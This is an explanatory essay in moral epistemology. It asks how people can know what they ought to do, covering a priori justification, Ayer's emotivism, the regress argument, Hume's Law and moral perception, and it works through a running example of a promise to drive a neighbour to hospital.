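# How we know what we ought to do: normative knowledge, the a priori and the limits of meaning

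## What is puzzling about knowing what we ought to do?

A normative claim is a claim about what someone ought to do, believe or feel, or about what is right, wrong or a reason for something. Moral claims, such as the claim that it is wrong to torture someone for fun, are one kind. Most people think they know many moral truths, and they teach them to their children. Moral epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with moral knowledge, asks whether people do know such things and, if so, how. Explaining how has proved difficult because neither of the two sources of knowledge that philosophers understand best, observation and the grasp of what words mean, seems sufficient for moral knowledge.

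### A promise and a concert ticket

Suppose you promised to drive a neighbour to hospital on Thursday, and she has no other lift. On Wednesday a friend offers you a ticket for a concert that clashes with the drive. You would love to go, but it is clear to you that you ought to drive her.

This verdict rests partly on ordinary facts. You remember making the promise, and she has told you that nobody else can take her. Neither fact is itself about what anyone ought to do, but a general claim connects them to the verdict. Roughly, the claim is that a promise gives a reason to keep it, and that an afternoon's pleasure is not reason enough to withhold promised help from someone who badly needs it. A general normative claim like this, with no particular empirical fact built in, is a pure principle. The verdict about Thursday is a mixed judgement, because it combines a pure principle with empirical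 facts.

We can be wrong about the facts or about the principle separately. If the hospital cancels the appointment, you no longer have to drive anyone there, but the principle is unchanged. Someone who accepted every fact and still thought the concert mattered more would be making a different sort of mistake (if it is one), and calling the hospital would not correct it.

Chudnoff, in *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology*, discusses a very similar case, in which you have promised to look after a friend's unruly dog and then get the chance of a long trip. The thought of leaving the dog may fill you with repulsion or shame. A priorists, who think that some moral judgements have a justification independent of sensory experience, hold that at least part of your justification lies in reason rather than in these feelings. But nobody could work out by thought alone that you made a promise to your neighbour,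 so the verdict about Thursday is at most partly a priori. The dispute is about the pure principle. Philosophers also disagree about whether you must already believe the principle, even tacitly, before you can properly infer the verdict from the facts.

### Three distinctions

A belief has a priori justification when its justification does not rest on sensory experience as evidence. Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, gives the usual description of it as the kind of justification that lucid thinking can achieve unaided. A standard example is the belief that a fortnight is longer than a week. A belief has a posteriori justification when sensory experience provides at least part of its support, as it does for the belief that bread nourishes people.

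The second distinction is between analytic and synthetic claims. A claim is analytic if understanding it is enough to justify believing it, and synthetic if not. "All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic, while "all bachelors are untidy" is synthetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* reports two other senses of "analytic". In Immanuel Kant's sense, a claim is analytic if the concept of its subject contains the concept of its predicate. In a later sense, it is analytic if swapping synonyms turns it into a truth of logic. Some philosophers have also supposed that meaning alone can make a sentence true. The definition used here does not assume this, since it concerns only what justifies a belief.

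Finally, a truth is necessary if it could not have been false, and contingent if it could have been. For example, three times five must equal half of thirty. But it is contingent that the sun will rise tomorrow, since, as Hume observed in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, we can conceive without contradiction that it will not.

These distinctions are different, so we can't assume that whatever thought alone can establish is also analytic and necessary, or that everything else is synthetic and contingent. For example, chemists needed experiments to discover that water is H2O, but on a widely held view water could not have been anything else, which would make this truth both necessary and a posteriori. Pure principles raise the question of whether a claim can be both a priori and synthetic. They also look necessary, as Kant insisted the moral law must be, whereas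 the verdict about Thursday is contingent, because you might never have made the promise.

### What experience contributes

A child has to learn what a promise is, by watching people make promises and probably break a few, before she can consider whether a promise gives a reason to keep it. But if she comes to accept that it does, her justification may not rest on what she watched.

The earlier encyclopedia entry explains why, using the example of bachelors. The concept of marriage is unlikely to be innate, so a person needs some experience of the world to believe that bachelors are unmarried, but once she has the concepts she needs no further experience. To find out whether bachelors are untidy, she would have to observe many of them or hear from someone who had. In the first case experience has an enabling role, because it gives her the concepts. In the second it also has an evidential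 role, and only the evidential role counts against calling a belief a priori. The fact that people learn about promises in childhood therefore does not show what justifies the principle.

A priori justification can still depend on experience that is not sensory. A pupil may believe a mathematical claim because her teacher says so, think through a few examples, and then suddenly see for herself that it is true. The entry concedes that this "seeing" is hard to describe as anything but an experience. But the experience is not sensory, so if it justifies her belief, the justification is a priori.

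A person can also have justification for a belief without holding the belief on that basis. The same entry gives the example of Vlad, who has excellent reasons to think that vampires do not exist, but who believes he is safe from them only because he eats garlic and wears a special cross. Similarly, on Thursday you might know about the promise and the missing lift, but conclude that you ought to drive her because your horoscope warned you against crowds. Your belief may be true, and you have good grounds for it, but it is not knowledge because it does not rest on those grounds. Epistemologists say that you have propositional justification but lack doxastic justification.

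The fault can be less obvious than reliance on a horoscope. Chudnoff describes a person who uses the promise as his premise and infers that he ought to care for the dog, but only because he is disposed to conclude this about any dog that a premise mentions. His premise is the right one, but he responds to its mention of a dog rather than to the promise. An explanation of moral knowledge therefore has to identify something that can justify a pure principle and also show how people's beliefs come to be based on it.

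### Four claims that cannot all be true

The puzzle can now take the form of four claims:

1. People know some substantive claims about what they ought to do.
2. Observation does not teach them these claims.
3. The meanings of the words do not settle these claims.
4. All knowledge comes from observation or from meaning.

The puzzle concerns pure principles, since observation obviously contributes to mixed judgements. Suppose, in line with claim 1, that you know the principle about promises. By claim 4, your knowledge comes from observation, meaning, or both. But by claims 2 and 3, neither source contributes anything to knowledge of the principle. So you do not know it, which contradicts the supposition. Anyone who accepts three of the four claims therefore has to reject the remaining one.

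The word "substantive" excludes some easy cases. If "murder" means wrongful killing, murder is wrong by definition, and few philosophers deny that thought alone can establish this. But knowing this doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular killing was wrongful. We can combine a substantive claim, such as the principle about promises, with non-moral facts to work out what to do.

Each of the four has some support. In favour of the first, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* notes that people treat moral claims as capable of truth, offering evidence for them and drawing inferences from them much as they do with claims of fact. The entry rightly adds that this is not decisive. People could argue in this way even if there were no moral facts.

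The classic text for the second is *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume asked his readers to examine a wilful murder from every side. He said they would find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no further fact that is the vice. Similarly, a film of your Thursday would show you making the promise and your neighbour waiting at her gate, but the "ought" would not appear in any frame.

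The third gains support from how people talk. Someone who denies that promises give reasons may strike you as callous, but she does not seem to misuse the word "promise" the way someone who spoke of married bachelors would misuse "bachelor". G. E. Moore based a famous argument on observations like this.

The fourth claim also descends from Hume. In *Sceptical Doubts* he divided all objects of inquiry into relations of ideas, such as the truths of geometry and arithmetic, which thought alone can discover, and matters of fact, which it cannot. In the *Treatise* he applied the same division to morals, claiming that the understanding either compares ideas or infers matters of fact, "nor is there any third operation". Before he turned to matters of fact and the example of wilful murder, he tried to show that vice does not consist in any relation. He described a sapling that grows from an oak's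 acorn and eventually overtops and kills the oak. Hume claimed that this case contains every relation present when a child murders a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. The argument depends on his list of four relations being complete: resemblance, contrariety, degrees of quality, and proportions of quantity or number. He admitted that he could not answer someone who proposed another relation until that person said what it was.

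Hume put the point in terms of relations between ideas. The logical positivists of the twentieth century restated it in terms of linguistic meaning, and claim 4 takes its wording from their version.

### Ayer's way out

A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) made him the leading English representative of logical positivism, and he rejected synthetic a priori knowledge for the rest of his career, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*. The sixth chapter of Ayer's book opens with the puzzle, which he raises as an objection to his own claim that "all synthetic propositions are empirical hypotheses". Statements of value seem to be synthetic, but they do not seem to be predictions about anyone's sensations.

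One way to save the thesis was to translate ethics into empirical terms. If "right" meant "generally approved of" or "likely to cause the greatest happiness", moral claims would belong to sociology or psychology. Ayer found this attractive but rejected it. A speaker can say without contradiction that some generally approved actions are not right, or that it is sometimes wrong to do what would cause the greatest happiness, so neither phrase can be what "right" means in ordinary language. He also rejected the idea that people know moral truths by intuition, because what seems certain to one person seems false to another, and he could see no test to decide between them. In his view, a moralist who insists that he simply knows is describing his own psychology.

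Ayer's solution was to deny that moral sentences state facts. On his view, if I tell you that you acted wrongly in stealing some money, I state only that you stole it. The word "wrongly" expresses my disapproval, as a tone of horror would. The general sentence "Stealing money is wrong" doesn't report a particular theft, so it states nothing that could be true or false. In the Thursday case, "You promised, so you ought to drive her" states that you promised and expresses an attitude, with a touch of command. The pure principle only expresses an attitude, so there is nothing in it to know. Ayer can therefore reject Claim 1 and keep the rest of his empiricism.

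Ayer distinguished this from the view that moral sentences *report* the speaker's feelings. A person can express boredom by her tone and gestures without asserting that she is bored. Only the report of a feeling, not its expression, is true or false, and observation can in principle check it. Hume's words are closer to the view that Ayer rejected, since Hume wrote that to call an action vicious is to mean that one has a feeling of blame on contemplating it. This may be partly why *Ayer's Ethical Theory* (2010) describes the chapter as both clearly influenced by Hume and inconsistent with him.

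The drawback of Ayer's position appears when people disagree. He accepted that, on his theory, a man who calls thrift a virtue and a man who calls it a vice do not contradict each other. He held that people really argue about the facts: the agent's motive, the effects of the action and the circumstances. When an opponent grants all the facts and still disagrees, people can no longer argue and resort to abuse. Much everyday moral argument fits this description. If your friend thinks your neighbour could easily take a taxi, your dispute is factual and you can settle it. But suppose he agrees that she cannot, agrees that you promised, and tells you to come to the concert anyway. On Ayer's account, neither of you has made a mistake. Charles Stevenson, who also took moral judgements to express attitudes, replied that people can disagree in attitude even where neither attitude is true or false.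 His reply explains how you and your friend can disagree, but it still does not make your friend wrong.

### Which claim to give up

There are other ways to reject claim 1 besides Ayer's. On the usual reading, J. L. Mackie thought that moral statements do aim at truth but are all false, because they presuppose objectively prescriptive facts and no such facts exist. Since knowledge requires truth, his view also rules out moral knowledge. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard start from a view close to Ayer's and try to preserve as much as they can of ordinary talk about moral truth and justification. How much of claim 1 they give up depends on how far they succeed.

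Other philosophers reject claim 2. Some hold that people can perceive that an act is wrong, or learn it through an emotional response. Some naturalists take moral facts to be very complicated empirical facts, which lets them say that moral disputes persist for the same reason hard scientific ones do. Hume, taken literally, arguably belongs here too, because you can find a fact about your own feeling of blame by looking inward, if that counts as observation.

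Analytic naturalists reject claim 3 because they think moral terms can be defined in non-moral terms, even if nobody has yet produced a satisfactory definition. Others reject it because they think a proper understanding of "promise" and "ought" is enough to justify the principle. W. V. Quine objected instead to the wording of the puzzle. He argued that there is no clear way to tell analytic sentences from sentences that people merely accept very firmly. If he was right, claims 3 and 4 both need restating before anyone can assess them. According to the earlier encyclopedia entry, most philosophers still accept the distinction.

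The remaining option is to reject claim 4, as Kant did and intuitionists do today. Boghossian (2021), in *Normative Principles are Synthetic A Priori*, argues that people have a priori justification for believing moral principles and that understanding the principles cannot by itself explain this justification. Defenders of this position can also point to apparent synthetic a priori truths outside ethics. A University of Notre Dame handout, *Boghossian & Harman on the analytic theory of the a priori* (2011), mentions geometry and the incompatibility of colours (nothing is red all over and green all over at once). An empiricist will try to show that each of these is really analytic or empirical.

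Claim 4, that all knowledge comes from observation or from meaning, is also hard to justify. It is hard to say which observations could establish it, and it does not look true by definition. Its defenders can offer it as a proposal about how to use the word "knowledge", but someone who thinks she knows that promises give reasons can decline the proposal. These objections do not identify another source of knowledge, so anyone who rejects claim 4 still has to explain how, other than through observation and a command of English, you could have learned that a concert ticket was not a good enough reason to leave your neighbour at her gate.

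## Why think that any ought-claim can be known independently of experience?

Philosophers have argued that if any moral beliefs are justified, some are justified a priori. The argument builds on what happens when someone keeps asking you to justify a moral claim. Suppose a friend asks why you ought to drive your neighbour somewhere. You answer that you promised and that she has no other lift. He accepts both facts but asks why they matter. You reply that a promise gives you a reason to keep it, and he asks why that is so. Eventually you will run out of claims. It then seems that either your last claim has some justification of its own, or nothing you said was justified.

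### The regress argument

A. C. Ewing, a British intuitionist, gave the argument in a few sentences of his *Ethics* (1953). He thought that only "a bold man" would expect to prove ethical claims from non-ethical ones. An argument with ethical premises gives us knowledge only if we know those premises already, and ethical facts are not the kind of thing that the senses discover. So if we know any ethical truths, we must know some of them immediately, without inferring them from anything else. Chudnoff spells this out in six steps:

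1. If any beliefs are justified, some are justified immediately and the others rest on those.
2. No moral belief is justified wholly by non-moral beliefs.
3. So if any moral beliefs are justified, some are justified immediately.
4. Only intuition can justify a moral belief immediately.
5. A belief that intuition justifies is justified a priori.
6. So at least some moral beliefs have a priori justification, unless none has any justification at all.

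The first step is foundationalism, a general theory of justification. Sparks (2019), in *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument*, lists three rivals to it. Coherentists allow beliefs to support one another in a circle, infinitists accept chains of justification that never end, and contextualists think that an unjustified belief can justify another. A coherentist could say that your belief about promises needs no foundation because it is justified by fitting with everything else you believe.

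Steps 4 and 5 depend on what an intuition is. Philosophers in Ewing's tradition took it to be a conscious state that, like perception, seems to inform us about something, but comes from reason rather than the senses. If a priori justification only has to be free of sensory evidence, step 5 is secure. Step 4 is less secure, because some philosophers think we can perceive wrongness or learn of it through emotion.

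The conclusion also depends on the assumption that some moral beliefs are justified. A moral sceptic can accept the first three steps, deny that anything justifies a moral belief immediately, and infer that no moral belief is justified. Ewing replied that ethics is not the only subject that needs intuition.

Ewing said very little in defence of step 2. Like earlier intuitionists, he assumed that Hume had established it.

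### What Hume's remark could mean

Hume complained in the *Treatise* that the moral systems he had read all made the same unannounced move. An author would begin with claims about God or human affairs, linked by "is" and "is not", and then suddenly every sentence would contain an "ought" or an "ought not". Hume said that "ought" expresses a new relation. The author should therefore explain it, and should give a reason for what seems inconceivable, namely that this relation could follow from others that are entirely different. Scholars disagree about whether Hume meant that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" or was only asking to see it done. The stronger claim is now known as Hume's Law, and Chudnoff separates four versions of it:

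- The logical version is that no moral proposition follows from non-moral propositions by logic.
- The conceptual version is that none follows from them by the relations among concepts, as "I leave in two weeks" follows from "I leave in a fortnight".
- The metaphysical version is that moral facts do not reduce to non-moral facts.
- The epistemic version is that no moral belief is justified wholly by non-moral beliefs.

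Only the epistemic version is step 2 of the regress argument, and it doesn't easily follow from the others. If I know that you leave in a fortnight, I can justifiably believe that you leave in more than a week, although the second claim doesn't follow from the first by logical form alone. So a logical gap need not be a gap in justification. Many physicalists also think that mental facts reduce to physical facts, but that knowing the physical facts would not be enough to justify every belief about the mind.

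The logical version has its own problem, which A. N. Prior pointed out in 1960. The premise that you promised to drive your neighbour entails that either you promised to drive her or you ought to drive her, because an either/or statement is true whenever one of its halves is true. If this either/or statement is moral, a non-moral premise has entailed a moral conclusion, and the logical version is false. If it is not moral, the logical version is still false, because the statement and another non-moral premise, that you did *not* promise to drive her, together entail the plainly moral conclusion that you ought to drive her, since ruling out one half of a true either/or statement leaves the other half.

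Logicians have tried to repair Hume's law. Charles Pigden and Gerhard Schurz made "moral" relative to an argument, so that the same either/or statement can count as moral in one argument and not in another. Campbell Brown thinks this is a mistake. He argues that if being moral is a property of the sentence itself, Prior has refuted at least one reading of the law.

Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, noticed that similar counterexamples arise outside ethics. They threaten the principles that no set of particular facts entails a universal claim and that facts about the past do not entail facts about the future. Hardly anyone gives up those principles because of an either/or sentence. Restall and Russell therefore proposed a single treatment for all such barriers to entailment, and Gillian Russell, in *How to prove Hume's Law* (2021), later proved a precise version of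 Hume's Law as one case of a general theorem.

Prior's dilemma is less of a problem for the regress argument, because nobody could use it to work out what to do on Thursday. If your only ground for the either/or statement is that you promised, learning that you did not promise removes that ground, and you can't conclude that you ought to drive her. If the either/or statement counts as moral, your memory of the promise is enough to justify believing it, so step 2 needs an exception for statements of this kind. But the step can still cover verdicts about what to do, which are the beliefs the argument is about.

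### Going straight from the facts to a verdict

A more direct objection to step 2 is that people routinely and justifiably infer moral verdicts from non-moral facts. For example, you believe that an old man has collapsed and is in pain, and you conclude that you ought to help him. Sparks accepts that such inferences are justified and argues that philosophers resist this view because they confuse entailment with justification. In most reasonable inferences, the premises do not guarantee the conclusion.

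The usual reply is that such inferences rely on an unspoken moral premise. William Frankena held that when we call an act wrong because it injures someone, we tacitly assume that injurious acts are wrong. Sparks answers that hardly anyone should assume this, because it is false. A weaker principle, that injury always counts against an act, conflicts with a retributive view of punishment, on which an act may be permissible partly because it injures. The principle that injurious acts are wrong if other things are equal is easier to accept, but it is unclear how we would know it, and it adds little to the original inference except the need to check whether other things are equal.

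Sparks also borrows a story from Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts the premises of a valid geometrical argument but not its conclusion. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first premises are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts it but still won't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, and then another. If every inference required a belief linking its premises to its conclusion, nobody could infer anything.

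This shows that some inferences need no linking premise, but not that moral inferences are among them. A defender of Hume's Law can point out that "ought" appears in the conclusion but not in the premises. Smithies (2022), in *Moral Knowledge by Deduction*, replies that a new term is not always a problem, since we can infer that something is coloured from the fact that it is red. In a case he takes from Gilbert Harman, you see some teenagers torturing a cat for fun. Smithies thinks you can deduce that they are doing something wrong without first knowing any general principle about cats. He notes that it is much easier to know that a particular murder is wrong than to state a principle that separates it from killing in self-defence or in a just war.

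Smithies also asks us to imagine that a trusted expert tells you, falsely, that the teenagers are only acting in a play. You would then no longer know that they were doing wrong. This makes sense if you inferred your verdict from what you took them to be doing. It is evidence against the idea that you simply saw the wrongness, but not against the idea that you relied on a tacit moral premise, because a verdict inferred from both a principle and the facts would depend on the facts in the same way.

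Promises make things harder for Smithies. The fact that your friend broke a promise does not entail that he acted wrongly, since he may have stopped to rescue a drowning toddler. If we add that he had no good enough reason, the premise is no longer non-moral. If we try to list every possible excuse in non-moral terms, the list never ends. Smithies accepts this but says that we know such endless lists anyway, just as he knows that his office contains no elephants, gorillas, waterfalls or black holes, though he has never run through everything it lacks. Kieran Setiya, who in 2012 defended the view that evidence in ethics is just evidence about other things, needs no such list, because he allows non-moral facts to support a verdict without entailing it. Nelson, in *The Possibility of Inductive Moral Arguments*, likewise defends inductive arguments from non-moral premises to moral conclusions.

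The most serious difficulty concerns what the inference responds to. Chudnoff's dog-sitter starts from the right premise, but his belief is not justified, because he would conclude that he ought to look after any dog that a premise mentioned. To be justified, he needs something to direct his inference to the promise. If that is the knowledge that promises matter morally, the inference relies on moral knowledge, and we have to ask how he acquired it. Inferring it from more non-moral facts would raise the same question again. If he can respond to the promise properly without such knowledge, step 2 is false. Chudnoff regards the matter as open.

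Carroll's tortoise gives the second answer some support, because even in logic people must at some point just reason correctly. But a sadist might infer "this is fine" from "this hurts the cat" as smoothly as you infer "this is wrong", and we need to know why only your inference produces knowledge. It is not enough that your premise can't be true unless your conclusion is. "This contains water" necessitates "this contains oxygen", but, as Smithies concedes, an ancient scientist could not have deduced the second from the first. Smithies therefore says that non-moral facts entail moral ones in a special *evidential* sense. Chudnoff worries that defenders of such accounts usually identify the relevant necessary truths as the ones we can know a priori, in which case they can't use those truths to explain how a priori knowledge is possible.

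In *Against inferential moral knowledge*, Backes (2025) rejects the whole approach. He raises doubts about the leading accounts, then constructs a new one designed to avoid their faults and argues that it fails too. *Making Moral Judgments on Adequate Grounds* (2025) proposes instead that evidence for the non-moral facts that make an act wrong can justify, without any inference, the belief that it is wrong. This would contradict step 4 but not step 2, because the justification would be immediate but would not come from intuition.

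### From an inference to a principle

Even though Smithies rejects step 2, he uses direct inference to argue for a priori moral knowledge, by having us reason from suppositions.

There is a familiar model in logic. You can suppose that it is raining and deduce that it is either raining or snowing. You can then drop the supposition and conclude that *if* it is raining, it is either raining or snowing. You know this without having looked at the weather. The moral version goes as follows:

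1. Suppose that a woman has promised to drive her neighbour to hospital, that the neighbour has no other lift, and that the woman would rather go to a concert.
2. She ought to drive her neighbour. (inferred from 1)
3. So if she has made such a promise in such circumstances, she ought to keep it. (dropping the supposition)
4. Nothing in the reasoning depended on who she was, so anyone in this position ought to keep the promise.

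If the step from 1 to 2 is a good inference when you know the facts, it should also be good when you merely suppose them. When you merely suppose them, nobody has observed a promise, so the conclusion does not rest on sensory evidence, and you have a priori knowledge of a principle.

Chudnoff draws on Wright to show that there is a hidden step between 2 and 3. To conclude the "if" statement, you must judge that 2 follows from 1 alone, and that judgement needs justification. You might have had the justification before you began, in which case the reasoning only brought it out and its source still needs explaining. Or you might gain it as you reason. Ewing would have favoured the second answer, because he thought that every inference involves "seeing" that the premises support the conclusion. The explanation would then rely on the intuition that Smithies hoped to do without.

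Doing the reasoning in one's head does not make the result a priori. Timothy Williamson describes a man who imagines a sample of crimson, recognises it as red, and concludes that all crimson things are red. The man also imagines a recent volume of *Who's Who*, recognises it as red, and concludes that all recent volumes are red. The two mental processes are almost the same, but the second conclusion seems to depend on what he has seen on shelves. Chudnoff and others have proposed a test, which is to ask what would happen if the man learned that his past experiences were hallucinations. This would undermine his belief about *Who's Who* but not his belief about crimson. The principle about promises seems to pass this test. If you discovered that every promise you had ever witnessed was a hallucination, you would need to revise many beliefs about your acquaintances, but you would have no new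 reason to doubt that promises ought to be kept.

Smithies claims that suppositional reasoning can give us certainty about moral principles. This is plausible for the principle that torturing cats for fun is wrong, which may have no exceptions. It is less plausible for the principle that you ought to keep your promises, because you may have to break one to save a drowning toddler. In real life, your background knowledge can rule out such exceptions, but when you suppose that you made a promise, you can rely only on what you have supposed. If you suppose too little, it doesn't follow that you ought to keep the promise. It may follow if you suppose every detail of your own situation, but the resulting principle will apply to hardly anyone else.

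### Kant's argument from necessity

Immanuel Kant argued for a priori moral knowledge from a different starting point, the kind of law that morality is supposed to be. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he said that everyone must grant that a moral law carries absolute necessity. He held that the command not to lie, for example, applies to all rational beings, not only to humans. Its basis therefore cannot be human nature or the circumstances in which people live, and Kant concluded that we must look for it a priori, in the concepts of pure reason.

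Kant treated necessity as a mark of the a priori in general. This now looks too quick, given examples like water and H2O.

Gideon Rosen doubts that pure principles are absolutely necessary. Many non-naturalists, who think that moral facts are not of the kind that the sciences study, think that neither the nature of lying nor the nature of wrongness settles that lying is wrong. If they are right, it is hard to say why lying couldn't have been fine even with people exactly as they are. Rosen suggests that moral principles have a weaker kind of necessity, which Kit Fine calls normative. The principles would have held however the non-moral facts had turned out, but they could have been different. This would still explain why your principle about promises survives when the hospital cancels the appointment, though it would not give Kant the necessity that he thought everyone must grant. Nor would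 it make the principles empirical, since a contingent truth can be a priori if something other than sensory evidence justifies it.

Besides appealing to necessity, Kant held that the basic moral principles are grounded in the nature of practical reason, the capacity that governs willing and action, and that reason has special insight into its own rules. His model was logic, whose laws he thought we can know independently of experience because they are the conditions for using the understanding at all. In the same way, a being who can deliberate about what to do already has what she needs to recognise the principles of deliberation. This is a proposal about how a priori moral knowledge is possible, for which the regress argument offers almost no explanation beyond the word "intuition".

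Stern (2022), in *Explaining Synthetic a priori Knowledge*, reconstructs an objection that G. E. Moore made to this kind of explanation in the case of geometry. Kant thought we can know that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles because our minds impose space as a form on what appears to us. Moore granted that if our minds are built this way, every triangle that appears to us will have angles with that sum. But he asked how we know that all human minds are built this way and always will be. That claim is itself universal and synthetic, so it is the sort of claim that Kant set out to explain.

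Stern presents the result as a dilemma. If Kant explains our knowledge of the mind by citing a further fact about the mind, he must also explain our knowledge of that fact, and so on without end. If he explains it another way, perhaps by saying that we can just see certain necessary connections, then we may be able to see the connections between triangles and angles directly, without any appeal to the mind. Stern thinks that making the claims about the mind analytic would not solve the problem, because Kant himself connects human experience with its supposed forms through a third thing, the unity of the self, which he would not need if the concepts already contained the connection.

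The same objection is easy to raise in ethics. Suppose we know that lying is wrong because practical reason forbids it in every rational being. How do we know that practical reason forbids it? If the answer is that this becomes clear on reflection, Ewing could say the same about the wrongness of lying without appealing to practical reason.

Stern suggests that Kant should appeal to norms for the mind rather than to how the mind is made. This answers Moore's worry that minds might start to work differently, because a norm can apply even to people who break it. But it raises a problem for explaining moral knowledge, because a norm for reasoning is itself a claim about how someone ought to reason, and our knowledge of such claims is what we wanted to explain.

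### How much of morality could be a priori?

Even if thought alone can justify some moral principles, it may not justify all of them. Lane (2018), in *A Critique of A Priori Moral Knowledge*, considers the claim that drink-driving is wrong. Like the verdict about Thursday, this claim combines empirical facts (accident statistics) with a normative premise, such as that causing fatal accidents is wrong. Many ethicists assume that we learn the statistics from experience and can always justify the normative premise by thought alone.

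Lane denies that this division always holds. He defines core moral propositions as the smallest set of determinately true claims from which we could justify the normative content of all the others. He argues that we need experience, alone or combined with a priori reasoning, to establish the content of at least one of them.

He defends this by arguing that theories that say otherwise face a dilemma. Either some of their core claims are not knowable a priori, or those claims are too indeterminate to justify anything. Take the principle that we ought to promote people's good. Thought alone may seem to support it, but the principle gives us no guidance until we know what people's good consists in. If a theorist answers that it consists in pleasure, knowledge or friendship, it is much less obvious that we could have learned this without living among people who had or lacked these things.

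Lane applies the dilemma to four theories, including Henry Sidgwick's self-evident axioms as developed by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, and finds serious difficulties in each. These difficulties are some evidence that a fifth theory would fail, but they do not rule out a better one. Lane's thesis is also compatible with Ewing's conclusion, because Ewing needed only *some* moral beliefs to be justified a priori, and Lane claims only that some core moral claims are not. Both could be right in the Thursday example. You may need no evidence to see that a promise gives you a reason to keep it, while your confidence that this reason outweighs a concert may come partly from having once needed a lift yourself.

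## Could perception, emotion or science supply moral knowledge instead?

Some philosophers think that experience can teach people what they ought to do, through perception, emotion or the kind of reasoning that scientists use. If experience can justify a pure principle, then claim 2 of the puzzle, that observation does not teach us such principles, is false. Refuting the regress argument would take less, because it fails if perception or emotion can justify even one moral verdict without help from other beliefs.

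### Seeing that something is wrong

Suppose you turn a corner and find some children pouring petrol over a cat and setting it alight. Harman (1977) wrote in *Ethics and observation* that you do not have to work anything out, because "you can see that it is wrong". This is a weaker claim than it may seem, because he thought all observation depends on theory. To see that children are burning a cat, you have to know what children, cats and petrol are, and someone with different beliefs would see something else in the same pattern of light. Likewise, someone who holds moral views will see wrongness.

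Calling a belief immediate can mean that you form it without conscious reasoning, or that its justification rests on no other belief. A chess master may see at a glance that White is losing, but her justification includes what she knows about chess. The regress argument concerns justification, so the speed of your verdict about the cat does not refute it.

McGrath (2004), in *Moral knowledge by perception*, argued that if people have any moral knowledge, they get some of it by perception. J. L. Mackie had claimed that moral knowledge would require a special faculty unlike our ordinary ways of knowing, and McGrath answered that ordinary perception is sometimes enough. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception*, such views appeal partly because they treat moral knowledge like other knowledge. Chudnoff credits McGrath's paper with making clear that the experience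 in Harman's example need not justify the verdict by itself, since background knowledge may contribute too.

In *Moral perception and its rivals* (2018), McGrath defended a modest version of moral perception by comparing it with other explanations of everyday moral knowledge. Her main example is ordinary wrongdoing witnessed in a grocery store car park. Wodak replied in *Moral perception, inference, and intuition* (2019) that inference can explain such cases, and that anyone McGrath persuades otherwise should turn to intuition. In *Doubts about Moral Perception* (2018), Vayrynen also argues that the standard examples are habitual inferences, which can happen so readily that they feel immediate.

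McGrath's 2019 book, *Moral Knowledge*, gives perception a supporting role. As Chudnoff describes the view, the senses supply new non-moral information, and people update their moral beliefs on it according to the rules of probability. Let E be the claim that these children are burning a cat for fun, and W the claim that they are doing something wrong. Before you turned the corner, you had little reason to believe W. But you were, say, 99% confident of W on the assumption that E is true. When you see the fire and become certain of E, the standard rule tells you to make your new confidence in W equal to your old confidence in W given E:

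new P(W) = old P(W | E) = 0.99

What you saw has made you nearly certain that the children are doing wrong. But your confidence in W *given* E was 99% before you looked and is still 99%, so what you saw cannot be your reason for that conditional confidence. It serves as a pure principle, and we still need to know what justifies it. Chudnoff generalizes the point. If the background knowledge includes moral knowledge, people must have acquired that moral knowledge somehow, perhaps a priori. If the background knowledge is entirely non-moral, perception seems to add nothing that an inference from non-moral facts could not provide, and it is already disputed whether such inferences can justify moral beliefs.

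McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, describes a case that is harder to fit into the calculation, in which people come to know that a kind of behaviour they thought unobjectionable is wrong by witnessing one instance of it. A soldier might always have thought that hazing recruits is harmless fun, until he watches it happen. If he was confident that hazing is fine, merely learning that some has taken place should not change his mind. He may have learned something non-moral, such as how frightened the recruit was, and have believed all along that it is wrong to terrify people for fun. Experience would then have corrected his view of the facts without changing his principle. McGrath herself suggests that a moral experience presents morally significant features in a privileged way. She thinks the states most likely to do this are perceptions with some help from feeling.

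### What is outside the visual field

On a more ambitious view, visual experience can justify a moral verdict without background knowledge. Its defenders can start from James Pryor's claim that if something perceptually appears to be so, that appearance gives you some justification for believing it, unless you have a reason for doubt. They can add Susanna Siegel's claim that perception presents kinds of things, actions and causes as well as colours and shapes. If it also presents wrongness, then seeing the burning cat is enough to justify the verdict that burning it is wrong.

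Chudnoff objects that what makes the verdict true is partly outside your visual field. When you see that a traffic light is red, the light that makes your belief true is in front of you. You may also see the light as a signal to brake, but the traffic laws that make it one are not in view. Similarly, whether the children are doing wrong depends on whether you have walked onto a film set, and perhaps on which moral principles are correct.

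The film set is not a serious problem on its own. A mule painted to look like a zebra could fool you at the zoo, and we do not conclude that nobody ever sees a zebra. The principles are a more serious problem, because however close you got to the cat, you would never see the principle that it is wrong to cause needless suffering. Preston Werner uses considerations like these to work out which normative properties we can perceive. He thinks the best candidates are evaluative properties that other considerations can override, rather than verdicts about what someone must do. On this view, you might see that being stranded on Thursday is bad for your neighbour, but you could not see that you ought to miss the concert.

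### Guilt on the morning after

Feelings may seem better suited than sight to reveal wrongness. Robert Audi gives the example of watching a lazy student copy from a conscientious student's exam paper. Besides disapproving, you feel indignation, and with it an awareness that the lazy student is breaking a moral rule. Some philosophers hold that such an emotion justifies a moral belief as sight justifies a belief about a traffic light. On their view, if your indignation presents the copying as wrong, you have some justification for believing that it is wrong.

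Michael Brady argues against this with this kind of case. You wake up after a party feeling guilty about how you behaved. Nothing in particular makes you doubt the feeling, but you don't conclude that you behaved badly. You try to remember what happened, and then ask whether it gives you a reason to feel guilty. This seems sensible, whereas it would be odd to respond to a red traffic light by looking for reasons to see it as red. Seeing the light settles whether it is red, but the guilt only makes you wonder whether you did anything wrong.

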